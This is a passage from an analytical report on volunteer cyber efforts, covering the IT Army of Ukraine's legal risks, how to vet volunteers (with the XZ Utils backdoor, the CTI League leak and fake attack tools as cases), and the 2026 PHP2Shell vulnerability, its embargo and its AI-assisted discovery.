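Civilians can also lose their protection from attack under the law of war, but only for as long as they take a direct part in hostilities. Guidance that the ICRC published in 2009 sets three conditions for direct participation. The act must be likely to harm the enemy's military operations or capacity, or to kill or injure people or destroy things that the law protects. It must cause that harm directly, and its purpose must be to support one side of the conflict against the other.

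Overloading a food-delivery website probably fails the first condition, while blinding a camera so that a drone can reach its target probably meets all three. The more militarily useful a volunteer's work is, the more likely the volunteer is to be a lawful target. Captured civilians can also be prosecuted for acts of war for which a soldier would have legal immunity. Since October 2022, most of the IT Army's volunteers have not known their targets in advance, so they cannot judge how much risk they are taking.

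A volunteer cyber force also creates a risk for other people. CSIS points out that thousands of people now have attack software they could later use for worse purposes.

### Who answers for the attacks

Under international law, a state is responsible for what private people do on its instructions or under its direction or control. The Ukrainian government has repeatedly denied that it controls the IT Army. Pia Huesch, an analyst at the British defence think tank RUSI, replied that the government had called for the hackers, given them instructions and continued to benefit from their work. Soesanto goes further, calling the government's direction of the DDoS attacks "pretty clear-cut".

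Soesanto compares them with a campaign in 2007, when Russian nationalists flooded Estonian websites for 22 days. No clear evidence of Russian state involvement emerged, but Western critics blamed Moscow for not stopping the attackers. In 2022 a European cybersecurity conference gave awards to Fedorov and the IT Army. Soesanto thinks Western countries are abandoning rules they spent a decade defending, and asks how they would react if a Russian-owned company in Germany collected ways to break into Ukrainian infrastructure.

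The comparison leaves out an important difference, since Estonia was at peace in 2007 and Ukraine was resisting an invasion. But a country defending itself must still follow the rules about what it may attack. Western governments will also find it harder to object to the next group of patriotic Russian hackers.

### The ICRC's rules and a cyber reserve

In October 2023 two ICRC advisers published eight rules for civilian hackers, which they drew from the existing law of war. In summary:

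1. Do not attack civilian objects.
2. Do not use malware or other methods that spread automatically and damage military and civilian targets indiscriminately.
3. When attacking a military target, do everything feasible to limit the effects on civilians.
4. Do not attack medical or humanitarian facilities.
5. Do not attack anything that the population needs to survive, or that could release dangerous forces, such as a dam.
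6. Do not threaten violence to spread terror among civilians.
7. Do not incite others to break the law of war.
8. Follow the rules even if the enemy does not.

The advisers also wrote that a government is responsible for hackers it directs, must not encourage them to break the law, must try to prevent violations by hackers on its territory, and must prosecute war crimes.

The IT Army's spokesman first told the BBC that the group had not decided whether to follow the rules. He said it already banned attacks on health care but could not avoid affecting civilians. Within days the group promised to do its best to comply. The attack on Russian banks that it claimed eight months later is hard to reconcile with the first rule, except on the narrow view of what an attack is. The 2022 attack on the pharmacy network would also have been hard to justify under a ban on health-care targets.

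Ukraine has considered giving some of its volunteers legal status. RUSI's *All Quiet on the Cyber Front* describes an early proposal for a cyber reserve within the military, reportedly inspired by Estonia's. In March 2023 a senior Ukrainian cybersecurity official told Newsweek that the government was drafting a law to bring the IT Army into the armed forces. In October 2025 a bill to create a military cyber force with a reserve passed its first reading in parliament.

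Reservists on active duty would be members of the armed forces, with a commander responsible for their choice of targets. The military could also check who they are before giving them work. But it could hardly enlist everyone in Berlin or Chicago who has installed a program. A reserve would suit a few thousand skilled Ukrainians much better than the anonymous crowd that made the IT Army famous. Members of that crowd would still face the same legal risks.

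## Admitting strangers without letting in attackers

The IT Army of Ukraine let anyone run its attack software, but its administrators chose who could join the team that broke into systems. Other volunteer efforts face a similar choice when some of their work involves private data, a widely used program or a hospital's defences. Their organisers have four security risks to manage:

1. **A hostile volunteer joins to do damage.** Someone using the name Jia Tan helped to maintain XZ Utils, a free program for compressing files, for about two years and then hid a secret way in for attackers.
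2. **An honest volunteer leaks.** A member of the CTI League, a group of security professionals who defended hospitals in 2020, gave its internal messages to journalists.
3. **An outsider attacks the volunteers.** In March 2022 criminals offered supporters of Ukraine a tool for attacking Russian websites that in fact stole their passwords.
4. **The work harms the people whose data the volunteers handle.** A public map of Haiti displayed text messages that identified people in danger.

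Vetting means checking who volunteers are before giving them access to people, data or systems. It mainly addresses the first risk, helps a little with the second, and hardly helps with the other two.

### What a screen catches and what it costs

Suppose 5,000 people apply to help and ten of them are hostile. The organisers' screen catches 80 percent of the hostile applicants and wrongly rejects 5 percent of the honest ones. It stops eight attackers, admits two and turns away about 250 people who wanted to help. In general, if *N* people apply, *H* of them are hostile, *c* is the share of hostile applicants that the screen catches and *r* is the share of honest ones that it rejects, then:

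attackers admitted = *H* × (1 − *c*)

helpers turned away = (*N* − *H*) × *r*

| Screen | Attackers admitted | Helpers turned away |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 0 |
| Catches 80%, rejects 5% of the honest | 2 | About 250 |
| Two such screens, one after the other | 0.4 | About 490 |
| Catches 95%, rejects 20% of the honest | 0.5 | About 1,000 |

The third row is too optimistic, because a false identity good enough to pass one screen will probably pass a similar one. About 97 percent of the people the first screen rejects are honest, so organisers have no reason to treat a rejected applicant as a suspect.

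Vetting 5,000 applications at ten minutes each takes 833 hours, or about two weeks of full-time work for ten people. A government security clearance can take months, so organizers of a surge have to rely on quicker, weaker checks.

The harm the two remaining attackers can do depends on what they can reach. If every member can publish a new version of the group's software, so can the attackers. If the organisers instead choose 50 of the roughly 4,740 members at random for that job, the chance of picking an attacker is only about 2 percent. But an attacker will volunteer for the sensitive jobs and work hard to get them.

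### How Jia Tan became a maintainer

Many Linux systems include XZ Utils, and on some of them administrators' remote login program loads part of the XZ Utils code. Lasse Collin designed the XZ file format with others in the 2000s and maintained the software unpaid. In *Timeline of the xz open source attack*, Cox (2024) reconstructs how Collin came to share control of the project with an attacker.

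Jia Tan sent a harmless patch in October 2021, then others that still look harmless in hindsight. In April 2022 someone called Jigar Kumar began complaining that the project was ignoring Jia Tan's work, although Collin had already accepted four of the patches. Another stranger, Dennis Ens, asked whether anyone still maintained the Java version. When Kumar wrote that the maintainer had lost interest, Collin answered that long-term mental health problems had limited what he could do, and that this was "an unpaid hobby project". Ens expressed sympathy, then asked why Collin did not pass one of the two versions to somebody else.

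By the end of June 2022, Collin was calling Jia Tan "practically a co-maintainer already". Jia Tan could change the code directly by that December and published a release the following March. In February 2024, 28 months after the first patch, Jia Tan added a backdoor that would have let the attacker run any command on an affected machine without logging in. Andres Freund discovered the backdoor and reported it privately on 28 March, 33 days after the release that contained it. By then it had reached test versions of Debian and Fedora, two widely used Linux systems.

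Kumar and Ens probably never existed. Cox cites the journalist Brian Krebs, who noticed that many of the email addresses appeared nowhere else on the internet, even in stolen data. Securelist, a research site run by the security company Kaspersky, likewise treats Jia Tan, Kumar and Ens as three identities that pressed Collin to hand over the project.

Collin's decision was reasonable given what he knew. He was overworked, one contributor had been doing useful work for months, and promoting good contributors is the usual remedy for a review bottleneck. A longer trial period might not have helped, since Jia Tan had already behaved well for more than two years. The clearer warning sign was the pressure from people with no history in the project. When such people demand that a maintainer give someone more power, the maintainer has good reason to slow down and ask an established contributor for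 a second opinion.

Undoing the damage can take years. Xygeni's *XZ Backdoor Attack* reports that in August 2025 the security company Binarly still found the backdoor in a dozen ready-made Debian packages on Docker Hub, a site for sharing software. Debian's team declined to remove them because it considered them historical records. Xygeni also says that two open-source foundations warned soon after the backdoor's discovery of similar attempts to take over JavaScript projects.

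### The CTI League's vetting and results

Four security professionals founded the Cyber Threat Intelligence (CTI) League on 14 March 2020. Within about five weeks it grew from a few dozen people to roughly 1,400 in 76 countries, according to CyberScoop's *Volunteer cybersecurity pros say they’ve stymied hacks against health care organizations*.

The CTI League's *join request* form required applicants to give their real name, job title, employer and LinkedIn profile, and asked which members could vouch for them. Administrators checked the answers. Amarillo College's *Chris George tabbed for COVID Cyber Threat Intelligence League* described the League as "trust-based, invitation-only". Members had to display their employer beside their name so that others knew whom they were talking to. Someone could invent a LinkedIn profile, so a member's recommendation was probably the strongest check,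 especially if that member had worked with the applicant.

The CTI League (2020) reported that in its first month it helped take down 2,833 online assets that criminals were using and identified more than 2,000 vulnerabilities in health-care institutions in over 80 countries. Slides by Rogers (2020), one of the League's founders, show that 2,818 of the takedowns were of malicious domains in general. Only 15 were of sites impersonating governments or health bodies, although the League's summary gives the figure as 17.

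The takedown figures measure activity, and Rogers admitted to CyberScoop that new threats appeared as fast as the volunteers removed old ones. The warnings to hospitals may have been more useful. Many organisations had not patched a known flaw in Pulse Secure, a remote-access program, and attackers were using it to plant ransomware, which locks files until the victim pays. The League later said that volunteers had prevented many incidents and saved many lives, but gave no count. A count would be hard to make because nobody knows which hospitals attackers would otherwise have hit.

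Vetting gave the League access that anonymous helpers would have struggled to get. About two weeks after its launch, the League invited police officers and staff of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the American agency that helps protect important networks, to join. It also helped the US Department of Health and Human Services fix a flaw that was sending visitors from the department's website to one that stole data.

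On 27 October 2020 attackers locked the computers of as many as 30 health-care providers, some of which had to turn ambulances away. The CTI League had already vetted its more than 1,500 members, but it gave the response to a task force of only 28 specialists. The task force used data from CISA and the League to trace the attackers' servers, help victims and warn likely targets.

A larger group, the COVID-19 Cyber Threat Coalition, had about 3,000 members and published a list of dangerous websites for others to block. According to Krebs on Security (2020), the coalition took potential entries from data donated by security companies and ran each one through about 70 companies' security products. An entry went on the list if ten or more products flagged it, and a volunteer checked it by hand if five to nine did. A hostile volunteer doing these checks could therefore affect only the borderline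 cases.

Checking the data instead of the person works well for a list of websites. It would not have worked for the League's warnings to hospitals, because a volunteer who finds a hospital's unrepaired flaw knows how to attack that hospital. The League had about half as many members as the coalition, but its smaller size probably did little harm, since its most sensitive work needed only a few dozen people whom hospitals and police would trust.

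### The League's disinformation work and the leak

The League's disinformation team caused it more trouble than its work on hospital networks. In *CTIL Files #1*, Shellenberger, Gutentag and Taibbi (2023) used documents and internal messages from a member to argue that the League belonged to a censorship scheme that military contractors had designed for the American and British governments. They report that members tracked anti-lockdown slogans, such as "we won't stay home", and kept a spreadsheet of Twitter profile details for people who posted anti-lockdown hashtags. Members also discussed creating fake accounts and getting into private groups. According to Public's *Pentagon Was Involved In Domestic Censorship Scheme, New CTIL Whistleblower Files Show*, one government employee posted 573 messages in the disinformation channel.

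The CTI League replied that hospitals had asked for the team because they could not cope with the amount of false information and fraud. The team was one of more than 30 and had about 150 active members, while the medical vulnerabilities team had more than 900. Volunteers could not remove posts, only report them through the same forms as anyone else. The League's founders all worked for private companies, and officials joined only after it was running.

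The League's reply about its main purpose is convincing. The accusation that the League was a model for government censorship relies heavily on the order of events and similarities between its documents and later official ones. But the reply does not explain why a group defending hospitals needed a spreadsheet of people who opposed lockdowns. "We won't stay home" is a political opinion, and collecting the names of people who hold it is more troubling in a group that also has a channel for contacting the police. If the journalists describe the documents correctly, the team's work had expanded well beyond fake hospital emails.

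The consequences also affected people who had nothing to do with that team. In December 2023 the League's founders received death threats, and members complained that CISA did nothing to support them, according to Politico's *Washington recruited private hackers for help. Far-right pressure is pushing them away*. Because of what had happened to the League, one company reduced a planned deal to give CISA ransomware data.

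The member who supplied the documents regarded the disclosure as whistleblowing, and many readers would agree, but for the League it was also a leak of internal messages by someone it had admitted. A group cannot tell from an applicant's name and employer whether that person will later object to what it is doing. Groups can reduce this risk by keeping to the work their members signed up for and by collecting less information that could be leaked.

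### Malware for volunteers

Soon after Russia's invasion of Ukraine, someone on Telegram offered what appeared to be Liberator, a program that volunteers used to flood Russian websites with traffic. Cisco Talos (2022), the technology company's research group, examined the file and found an infostealer, which copies passwords and cryptocurrency wallets from a victim's computer and sends them to a thief.

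The stolen data went to an internet address in Russia, but criminals had been using the same address to distribute infostealers since at least November 2021. Cisco Talos therefore concluded that existing thieves were probably taking advantage of the war. They only had to post where people were looking for a way to help, and did not need to infiltrate any volunteer group.

Even the genuine Liberator required users to trust whoever ran its server. Cisco Talos found nothing obviously malicious in the program, but it fetched its list of targets from that server, so the server's operator could choose what users' computers attacked.

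Vetting volunteers does not help when they are the victims of fake downloads. Organisers can announce one official download address on the first day, before imitations spread. They can also publish a checksum, a short code computed from the file that changes if anyone alters the file.

A stolen password also threatens the rest of the group. The thief can bypass screening by logging in as a volunteer whom the organisers have already vetted. Multifactor authentication makes this harder, and limiting what each account can open reduces the damage if a thief gets in.

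### People on the map

After the 2010 earthquake in Haiti, Mission 4636 translated text messages that contained personal details, so it kept them private and even tried to avoid public calls for volunteers. But the Boston students' crisis map displayed some of the messages. Munro wrote on his blog Jungle Light Speed that this exposed the identities of people at risk, and recommended that future projects keep data private by default.

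Meier, the students' leader, defended publishing the messages on iRevolutions. He had consulted two lawyers and would not have published them if either had advised against it. He also argued that relief organisations could use the map, and credited it with helping the US Marine Corps save hundreds of lives.

But a lawyer's opinion that publication is legal does not establish that it is safe for the person who sent the message. Relief workers could have used a password-protected map instead. That would have excluded some small organisations that nobody had thought to invite, a serious drawback in the first days of a disaster, but the group could have given them access when they asked. Removing names is a partial solution at best. A hypothetical message from "a pregnant woman alone behind the blue church" would identify her to everyone in the neighbourhood.

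The danger is greater in a conflict. After floods in Pakistan, volunteers mapped the relief effort while the Taliban were threatening foreign aid workers. George Chamales, who had led the technical side of several such maps, pointed out in MIT Technology Review's *Why Crisis Maps Can Be Risky When There’s Political Unrest* (2011) that the map showed where to find those workers. Nobody had yet recorded a case of a political enemy misusing a crisis map. As a precaution, volunteers mapping the conflict in Libya still started with a password-protected map and kept its information separate from the public map they opened later.

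### Limiting what each person can reach

Organisers can open harmless work to everyone and vet only the people who want to do something riskier.

| Work | Who can do it | Safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Copying public figures, tracing maps, proposing patches | Anyone | A reviewer checks each result, and volunteers see no private data |
| Reading private messages, warning hospitals, repairing a flaw under embargo | People whose identity the organisers have confirmed | Each person sees only what the task requires, and access ends with the task |
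| Publishing releases, exporting private data, granting access | A few people with a long record or strong personal references | Two people approve every action |

This arrangement makes strict vetting practical. Suppose that only 300 of the 5,000 applicants want to do sensitive work, and that all ten attackers are among them. The organisers can use the strict screen, which catches 95 percent of attackers and rejects 20 percent of honest applicants, on those 300 alone. On average, it admits half an attacker and turns away 58 honest people, who can still do public work. Even if each check takes an hour, the screening takes 300 hours, compared with 833 for a ten-minute check of every applicant, and the public work can start immediately.

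The rule that two people must approve a release guards against a single attacker, a single stolen password and many honest mistakes. But the second person has to examine the release, not just approve it. Jia Tan's package contained a malicious file that was missing from the project's public source code, so a colleague who compared the two might have noticed it, though such packages often contain extra files for legitimate reasons. According to Cox, Collin himself probably missed a subtle typo that Jia Tan used to disable one of the program's protections.

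Requiring two approvers can also delay an urgent release, particularly if one of them is asleep. A group can appoint four or five approvers in different time zones and let any two of them approve a release. XZ Utils had only Collin and, later, Jia Tan in that role. In a new group, the founders can do this job at first if they knew one another before the crisis.

### Cheap false identities

Jia Tan's first patches date from 2021, a year before ChatGPT appeared. By 2026, AI models could write useful patches, answer technical questions and keep up a friendly correspondence for months. One attacker can therefore pose as many patient contributors at once, and as the strangers who praise them and demand their promotion. The AI-written reports that cURL received are less dangerous because they mostly waste reviewers' time and do not depend on gaining anyone's trust.

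Suppose an attacker adds 1,000 fake applicants to the 5,000 in the example. The screen that catches 80 percent of malicious applicants would now admit 202 of them instead of two. To keep the number at two, it would have to catch 99.8 percent. Checking the extra applications at ten minutes each would also take another 167 hours, so an attacker could slow down a surge just by submitting applications.

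A polished profile, a history of small helpful patches and several enthusiastic supporters are weaker evidence that an applicant is trustworthy than they were in 2021. A recommendation from someone who has met the applicant is much harder to fake, and so is confirmation from an employer whose phone number the organisers looked up themselves. Because an attacker who gets in can vouch for others, organisers can record who vouched for whom and wait before letting new members recommend anyone.

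Banning AI-written contributions would do little to keep attackers out, because many honest volunteers also use AI and an attacker would not admit to using it. Reviewers have to judge the patch or figure itself, regardless of who or what produced it.

Relying on personal contacts favours people who already know someone. Youyang Gu, the COVID-19 forecaster from outside epidemiology, might not have found an epidemiologist to vouch for him, but he did not need one because his work used public data and anyone could score his forecasts.

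## Repairing software when AI finds the flaws

In 2026, the maintainers of several widely used open-source programs ran short of time to review submissions from strangers, because AI models had made it easy to search code for vulnerabilities and write reports about them.

### The load on maintainers

cURL's maintainers used to pay a reward, or bug bounty, to people who reported real vulnerabilities. They ended it in January 2026 because they were receiving so many poor AI-written reports. A false report can describe a flaw in convincing detail, and a maintainer may need hours with the code to establish that the flaw does not exist.

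By spring the reports were often correct, but there were too many of them. Better reports can even add to maintainers' work, because a false report needs no further work once it has been refuted, while a correct one also needs a patch, tests and a new release. The bottleneck then moves from checking reports to fixing the flaws.

OpenSSL, which encrypts much of the traffic on the internet, went from about nine security reports and enquiries a month to about 70. If each takes four hours to investigate and answer, the monthly work has grown from 36 hours, which a few volunteers can do in their evenings, to 280 hours, which is nearly two people's full-time work.

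Linus Torvalds, the creator of Linux, said duplicate reports had made the security mailing list for its kernel, the core of the operating system, almost unmanageable. People who run similar AI models on the same code tend to find the same flaws, and because the list is private, they can't see what others have already reported. Duplicates are still somewhat useful, because if five honest people find a flaw in the same week, an attacker can probably find it too.

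PHP, the web programming language, had similar trouble. In May 2026 the PHP Foundation (2026), a non-profit that pays developers to work on the language, set up a team to help maintainers of PHP projects sort reports of flaws. The foundation complained that lazy AI-written reports wasted maintainers' time and buried the genuine ones. The team also began scanning projects itself, and PHP Foundation's *One Month of Ecosystem Security Engineering* (2026) describes a shared tool, Scrutineer, meant to stop people who scan projects from duplicating one another's work.

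A small group of volunteers and paid contractors handles security reports about PHP itself. A member reads each report and tries to reproduce the problem before anyone in the group gives a verdict (Daubois, 2026, *How the PHP Security Team Handles Your Reports*). Between 1 July and mid-October 2026, the group published 15 vulnerabilities and worked through more than 100 reports that were invalid, duplicates or impossible to reproduce. During the same months, it was secretly preparing the most urgent repair in PHP's history.

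### A flaw that waited two years

The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026), published on 21 October, the day of the emergency release, gives the fullest account of the problem. The first signs appeared in 2024, during PHP's first external security audit in years. While fixing another issue the auditors had reported, a developer under contract to the Foundation noticed a deeper flaw. In theory an attacker might have been able to exploit it, but nobody found a way, and other flaws were clearly dangerous.

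The security team drafted several repairs, but each had a serious drawback. One would have broken existing programs, and another might have given attackers a new way to knock servers offline. A third would have forced changes to thousands of extensions that other people maintain (Constantin 2026, *A structural failure*). The team made decisions by consensus and feared picking the wrong repair. The few developers who knew that part of PHP well enough also had many other duties, so the work stalled and restarted for months. The Foundation called the delay "a structural failure" and blamed the team's decision-making process and lack of resources.

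Greig (2026) writes in *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August* that officials took no action in 2024. By the Foundation's account, this is too harsh, because the team worked on repairs but never finished any.

On 30 July 2026 the security firm Calif began another audit of PHP under Patch the Planet, an OpenAI programme that gives open-source projects access to otherwise restricted AI models for security work. Twelve days later a Calif researcher reported a way to use the flaw to run code on a server without logging in. OpenAI independently reported the same underlying cause that day. On 24 August the security company Wiz reported further methods of attack, as did OpenAI on 18 September.

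*Widespread PHP Flaw May Cause Many Site Outages Today* (Krebs, 2026) quotes Wiz's researchers, who wrote that the attack required an extremely complex chain of steps, close to the limit of what people could work out, and that AI models had made it much easier. The old flaw and a second, related one together became known as PHP2Shell.

Wiz and OpenAI both have reasons to present AI as important here, but the dates support their account. Specialists had known about the flaw for two years without finding a way to exploit it, and it became an emergency less than two weeks into an AI-assisted audit.

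### Ten weeks under embargo

The repair became the top priority for everyone working on security at the Foundation. In *Volker Dusch on the PHP RCE Vulnerabilities and Disclosure*, an interview with Barnes (2026), Volker Dusch, who handled communication, credited three developers, Ilija, Arnaud and Jakub, with the code. They could drop everything else because the Foundation pays them full time. The same mistake could occur in many places, and they had to find every instance because missing one would have meant another release.

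Arghire (2026) reported in *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities* that PHP patched another seven critical vulnerabilities on 19 November, one of which came from an incomplete repair of PHP2Shell. More reviewers might have caught the mistake in October, but only if they knew the code well.

The patch then had to reach the servers running PHP. The PHP project publishes source code, but most administrators install a package, a ready-made copy prepared for their operating system. The security team therefore gave the patch in advance to the organisations that build these packages, such as Debian, Ubuntu and Red Hat. OpenAI and Wiz contacted large cloud hosts that the team did not know. The team also worked with companies that filter website traffic, such as Cloudflare, so that these companies could block attacks on sites that were slow to update.

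The release came 71 days after Calif's report. Nils Adermann, a Foundation board member, said close to 100 vendors were working under the embargo by the end.

### The leak and the release

The team had planned to release the patches at 14:00 UTC on 22 October. The table shows what happened instead.

| Date and time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 17 October | Amazon records an attempt to exploit the flaws |
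| 20 October, about 15:00 | The flaws' official identification numbers start circulating online, with a wrong release time and an exaggerated severity score |
| 20 October, about 20:00 | Calif mistakenly publishes a video of its attack working, then deletes it, but copies spread |
| 21 October, 03:02 | Cloudflare starts filtering out attack traffic |
| 21 October, 07:41 | Chainguard, a company that supplies packaged software, publishes copies of PHP with the fix |
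| 21 October, 13:40 | PHP releases the patches |

The identification numbers did not reveal how the flaws worked, but attackers could infer from them that PHP was worth examining. The team moved the release a day earlier. It did not release the patches immediately because distributors were still building packages, and many users would have had no easy way to update.

Ondřej Surý, one of the people who built the packages, does this work as a volunteer. He has packaged PHP since version 5, and his day job is directing domain-name engineering at the Internet Systems Consortium, a non-profit. Administrators use his packages to update large numbers of servers without having to build PHP from source code themselves. *PHP’s Emergency Fixes Highlight Reliance on Limited Security Staff* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that he told The Atlantic, "If I was not available, it would take more time," and added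 that some administrators would not have the skills. Dan Moren, a technology writer who runs his own server, had long wondered why the source of his PHP updates was named after someone called Ondřej. His article *The one guy who manages most of PHP distribution is a volunteer* (2026) describes updating that server on paternity leave while holding a sleeping baby.

Volunteers played an important part in the emergency, but Surý had already been packaging ordinary releases for many years. That experience let him package an urgent one quickly, and administrators already trusted his copies.

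### The scale of the exposure

W3Techs, which surveys website technology, found PHP on 69.3 percent of the sites whose programming language it could identify. A VirusTotal analysis that Greig cites counted 5.1 million internet addresses running PHP. At least 758,000 of them, or 15 percent, used versions the project no longer supported. Only 85,000, under 2 percent, had the newest release available before the emergency.

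The last figure makes administrators look more careless than they are, because distributors such as Debian often add security patches to an older version without changing its main version number. An up-to-date server can therefore look old from outside. But some of the exposure will last for years. The patches covered PHP 8.2 and later, with limited help for versions 7.4 to 8.1, and Cisco Talos estimated that roughly half of vulnerable systems might never receive a patch.

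Companies and governments took hundreds of websites offline on 21 October, Greig reports. Many owners did so without waiting to find out whether they were at risk. Many sites went offline before the patches came out, according to *How the security community found the PHP flaws* (Krazit, 2026). This was a sensible precaution for a site that can close for a day without hurting anyone, because its owner can restore it as soon as it is patched.

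Others spent the day finding out whether they ran PHP, where to get the right package and how to tell whether it had been installed, according to InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026). Someone with modest technical knowledge can help with all three tasks.

### Were mass attacks averted?

*PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) reported that attackers began trying the flaws on a large scale soon after the release. Attempts had reached the millions by 22 October, according to the headline of *PHP2Shell attacks began four days before patches, Amazon says* (Riley, 2026). But a program can quickly try the same attack on a million addresses without succeeding at any of them.

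Some attacks succeeded. *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network* (Corvin, 2026) reports that intruders linked to China hit targets in four countries, compromised 24 firewalls and got into a network connected with the US government. A firewall controls the traffic entering and leaving a network, so compromising 24 of them can matter more than compromising thousands of hobby websites.

The mass break-ins that many specialists had expected did not come in the first days. Whittaker (2026), who had also expected them, wrote on 30 October in *PHP had a rough week for security* that they had been largely averted. SC Media UK reached much the same conclusion in *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive*.

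Whittaker gives two explanations. The embargo largely held, so the biggest hosts had patches ready, and the flaws were also hard to exploit, which probably stopped most attackers. Nobody can separate the two effects, because there is no case of the same flaws without an embargo to compare against. The early count may also be too low. Wiz expected attackers to plant hidden programs that would let them return later, and site owners may not notice these for months.

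### The Chainguard dispute

Like other distributors, Chainguard had received the patch early under the embargo. It published the patch about six hours before PHP did. Dan Lorenc, Chainguard's chief executive, defended the decision on LinkedIn, and Adermann replied there. Barnes (2026) sets out both accounts in *Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo* and sides with Adermann.

Lorenc's case begins on Friday 16 October, when one of the original researchers told Chainguard that something was coming in PHP. That night Chainguard found the flaw itself by giving an AI model a basic prompt to look for bad vulnerabilities in PHP. It received full details on Saturday and helped test the patches. By Tuesday night, Lorenc says, several other security vendors had confirmed seeing exploits in use. He concluded that attackers could find the flaw as easily as his staff had, and that too much was already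 public. He adds that disclosure guidelines allow an early release once there is evidence of attacks, and that Chainguard gave the fixed copies to everyone, not only its customers.

Adermann denies that anyone had confirmed an exploit. He says the vendors had reported only probing, and that nobody had reported a successful attack by the time of the release. He also says Chainguard acted without communicating with the PHP team, while Lorenc says he notified the group immediately. Both accounts could be true if Lorenc told other members after deciding, but neither man says exactly who heard what, or when.

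The Foundation's main complaint is that anyone could study Chainguard's copies to learn what the fix changed, while most users were still waiting for a patch. Dusch adds that people can now turn a patch into an attack much faster. Lorenc's argument about AI also supports the Foundation's complaint, because if a basic prompt is enough to find the flaw in the old code, an attacker who can compare the old code with the new should find it even sooner.

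*PHP2Shell Exploitation Attempt Detected Four Days Before Disclosure* (Poireault, 2026), published after the release, reports that Amazon recorded an exploitation attempt on 17 October. This helps Lorenc's case more, because it suggests that at least one attacker knew about the flaws while the embargo was still in force. Whittaker thinks skilled attackers had either stolen the details or found the flaws independently. Krebs wrote on release day that experts said attackers were already using working exploits. But Amazon's record doesn't show that the attempt succeeded, and the Foundation says its security team had found no functional exploit by the time of the release.

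*Critical PHP Security Release Coming Tomorrow (October 21)* (Redmond, 2026) quotes PHP's announcement of 20 October, which reserved the right to release early if details became public or attacks appeared. Lorenc was therefore applying much the same standard as the PHP team, but the team had reserved that judgement for itself. Distributors could give only a few of PHP's users a patch before the others had one, and the full release was a few hours away. Breaking the embargo seems to have been a mistake given what Lorenc knew then, although the early copies had done no known harm by the time of the release, since Adermann said nobody had reported a successful attack by then.

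### Secrecy and newcomers

An embargo becomes harder to keep as more people join it. Let *n* be the number of organisations that know the secret and *p* the chance that any one of them leaks it or publishes early. If they act independently, then:

chance of a breach = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If *p* is 1 percent, the chance is about 10 percent for ten organisations, 63 percent for 100 and 98 percent for 400. In practice, one leak makes the next more likely. Lorenc, for example, gave the earlier leaks as one of his reasons.

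PHP's team had good reason to accept this risk for a large distributor, because a single package could protect thousands of servers, but much less reason to accept it for a stranger offering to help with the code. Few people understood that part of PHP well enough to repair it, and the developers writing the patch would have had to spend weeks teaching a newcomer. The XZ Utils attack had also shown that a stranger with a good record of contributions could be an attacker.

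Secrecy therefore kept newcomers out for the ten weeks in which the developers wrote the patch. A public surge could begin only on 21 October, when the remaining work was mostly installing the patch, checking that it worked and looking for cases it did not cover.

Some of the public's help on release day made things worse. People shared screenshots of what looked like working attacks, but Dusch found that several of those he checked worked only on a specially altered copy of PHP. Anyone who took them seriously wasted time that was already short.

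AI also makes long embargoes riskier. Suppose an attacker has a 5 percent chance of finding the flaw independently in any given week. Over ten weeks, the chance is about 40 percent. If better AI models raise the weekly chance to 15 percent, the total rises to about 80 percent over ten weeks and 48 percent over four. These rates are invented, but Calif and OpenAI reported the same cause on the same day, and Chainguard took one night to find it after a hint about where to look.

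Maintainers could shorten embargoes so that volunteers can join sooner, but that would leave less time to write and package the patch. They could instead add people they already know and trust to the secret part of the work, or repair a flaw before anyone has shown how to exploit it, which PHP had two years to do.

### Money, staff or volunteers

The Foundation's explanation is mostly about money and staff. It says that without its funding, several people could not have worked on the problem full time, through weekends and eventually around the clock. According to Whittaker, the Foundation also complains that bug reports keep rising while the number of contributors stays about the same, and that big technology companies don't pay their share. Tom's Hardware's *Lack of staff and funding* likewise blames the emergency on a shortage of both, and says that the project has only one full-time employee.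 That can be consistent with the three full-time developers Dusch praised, because Daubois describes the developers the Foundation funds as contractors.

The Foundation has an interest in this explanation because it is asking for donations. But it also admitted to a serious failure of its own, which makes its account more believable.

Surý is harsher. "Open-source sometimes feels like exploitation," he told The Atlantic, in an interview that Moren quotes. He wants the companies that benefit most to pay for the hours put in by people like him, who he warns will otherwise lose the motivation to continue. His view that volunteering is a poor basis for this work carries a lot of weight because he is a volunteer himself.

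The chronology mostly supports them. Germany's Sovereign Tech Agency used public money to fund the 2024 audit, a contractor noticed the flaw, a security firm showed how dangerous it was, and paid developers repaired it. A thousand newcomers in August 2026 would have contributed very little to this work.

But money would not have solved everything. In 2024 the team already had several possible repairs and could not choose between them. More staff might have made each option easier to test, but a team that needs everyone to agree can get stuck at any size. Two reforms that cost little are aimed at this problem. The team has since started to change its rules so that a majority can decide, and according to Greig, the Foundation says that a serious flaw stuck in this way would now reach its leadership much sooner.

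Volunteers might also have helped earlier, with the repair that required changes to thousands of extensions. The team rejected that repair partly because it seemed impossible to coordinate. But adapting extensions is close to ideal work for a large group, since each extension is a separate job, the code is often public, and a test can show whether it still runs. In 2024 nobody knew how to attack PHP through the flaw, so the team could perhaps have presented the change as ordinary maintenance. A curious attacker might have wondered why so many people were suddenly changing the same thing, but this might still have been safer than leaving the flaw in place for two years.

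After the patch was released, there weren't enough people to install it. Small organisations often have nobody who knows what their website runs on, and volunteers could help them much as DEF CON Franklin's volunteers help water utilities. But a volunteer can't update a server without its owner's permission, and the owners of neglected servers are often the hardest to reach.

### Coalitions for repair

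Companies, foundations and open-source projects responded to the flood of reports by forming coalitions, including Akrites and Gold Eagle, to find and repair flaws before attackers could use them. Project Glasswing tries to prepare software for a time when attackers have similar AI tools, according to the PHP Foundation's announcement in May. Alpha-Omega, which funds open-source security work, helped the Foundation scan PHP with Anthropic's Claude Mythos earlier in 2026.

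PHP's experience with Patch the Planet shows what such a programme can do well. Outside specialists with powerful models established within two weeks that an old, doubtful problem was urgent. OpenAI and Wiz then helped to reach hosts and check the patches. Krazit describes the process as in some ways a model of cooperation between security researchers and AI companies, but one that broke down at the last moment. Calif, the firm that had found the attack, also published the video by mistake.

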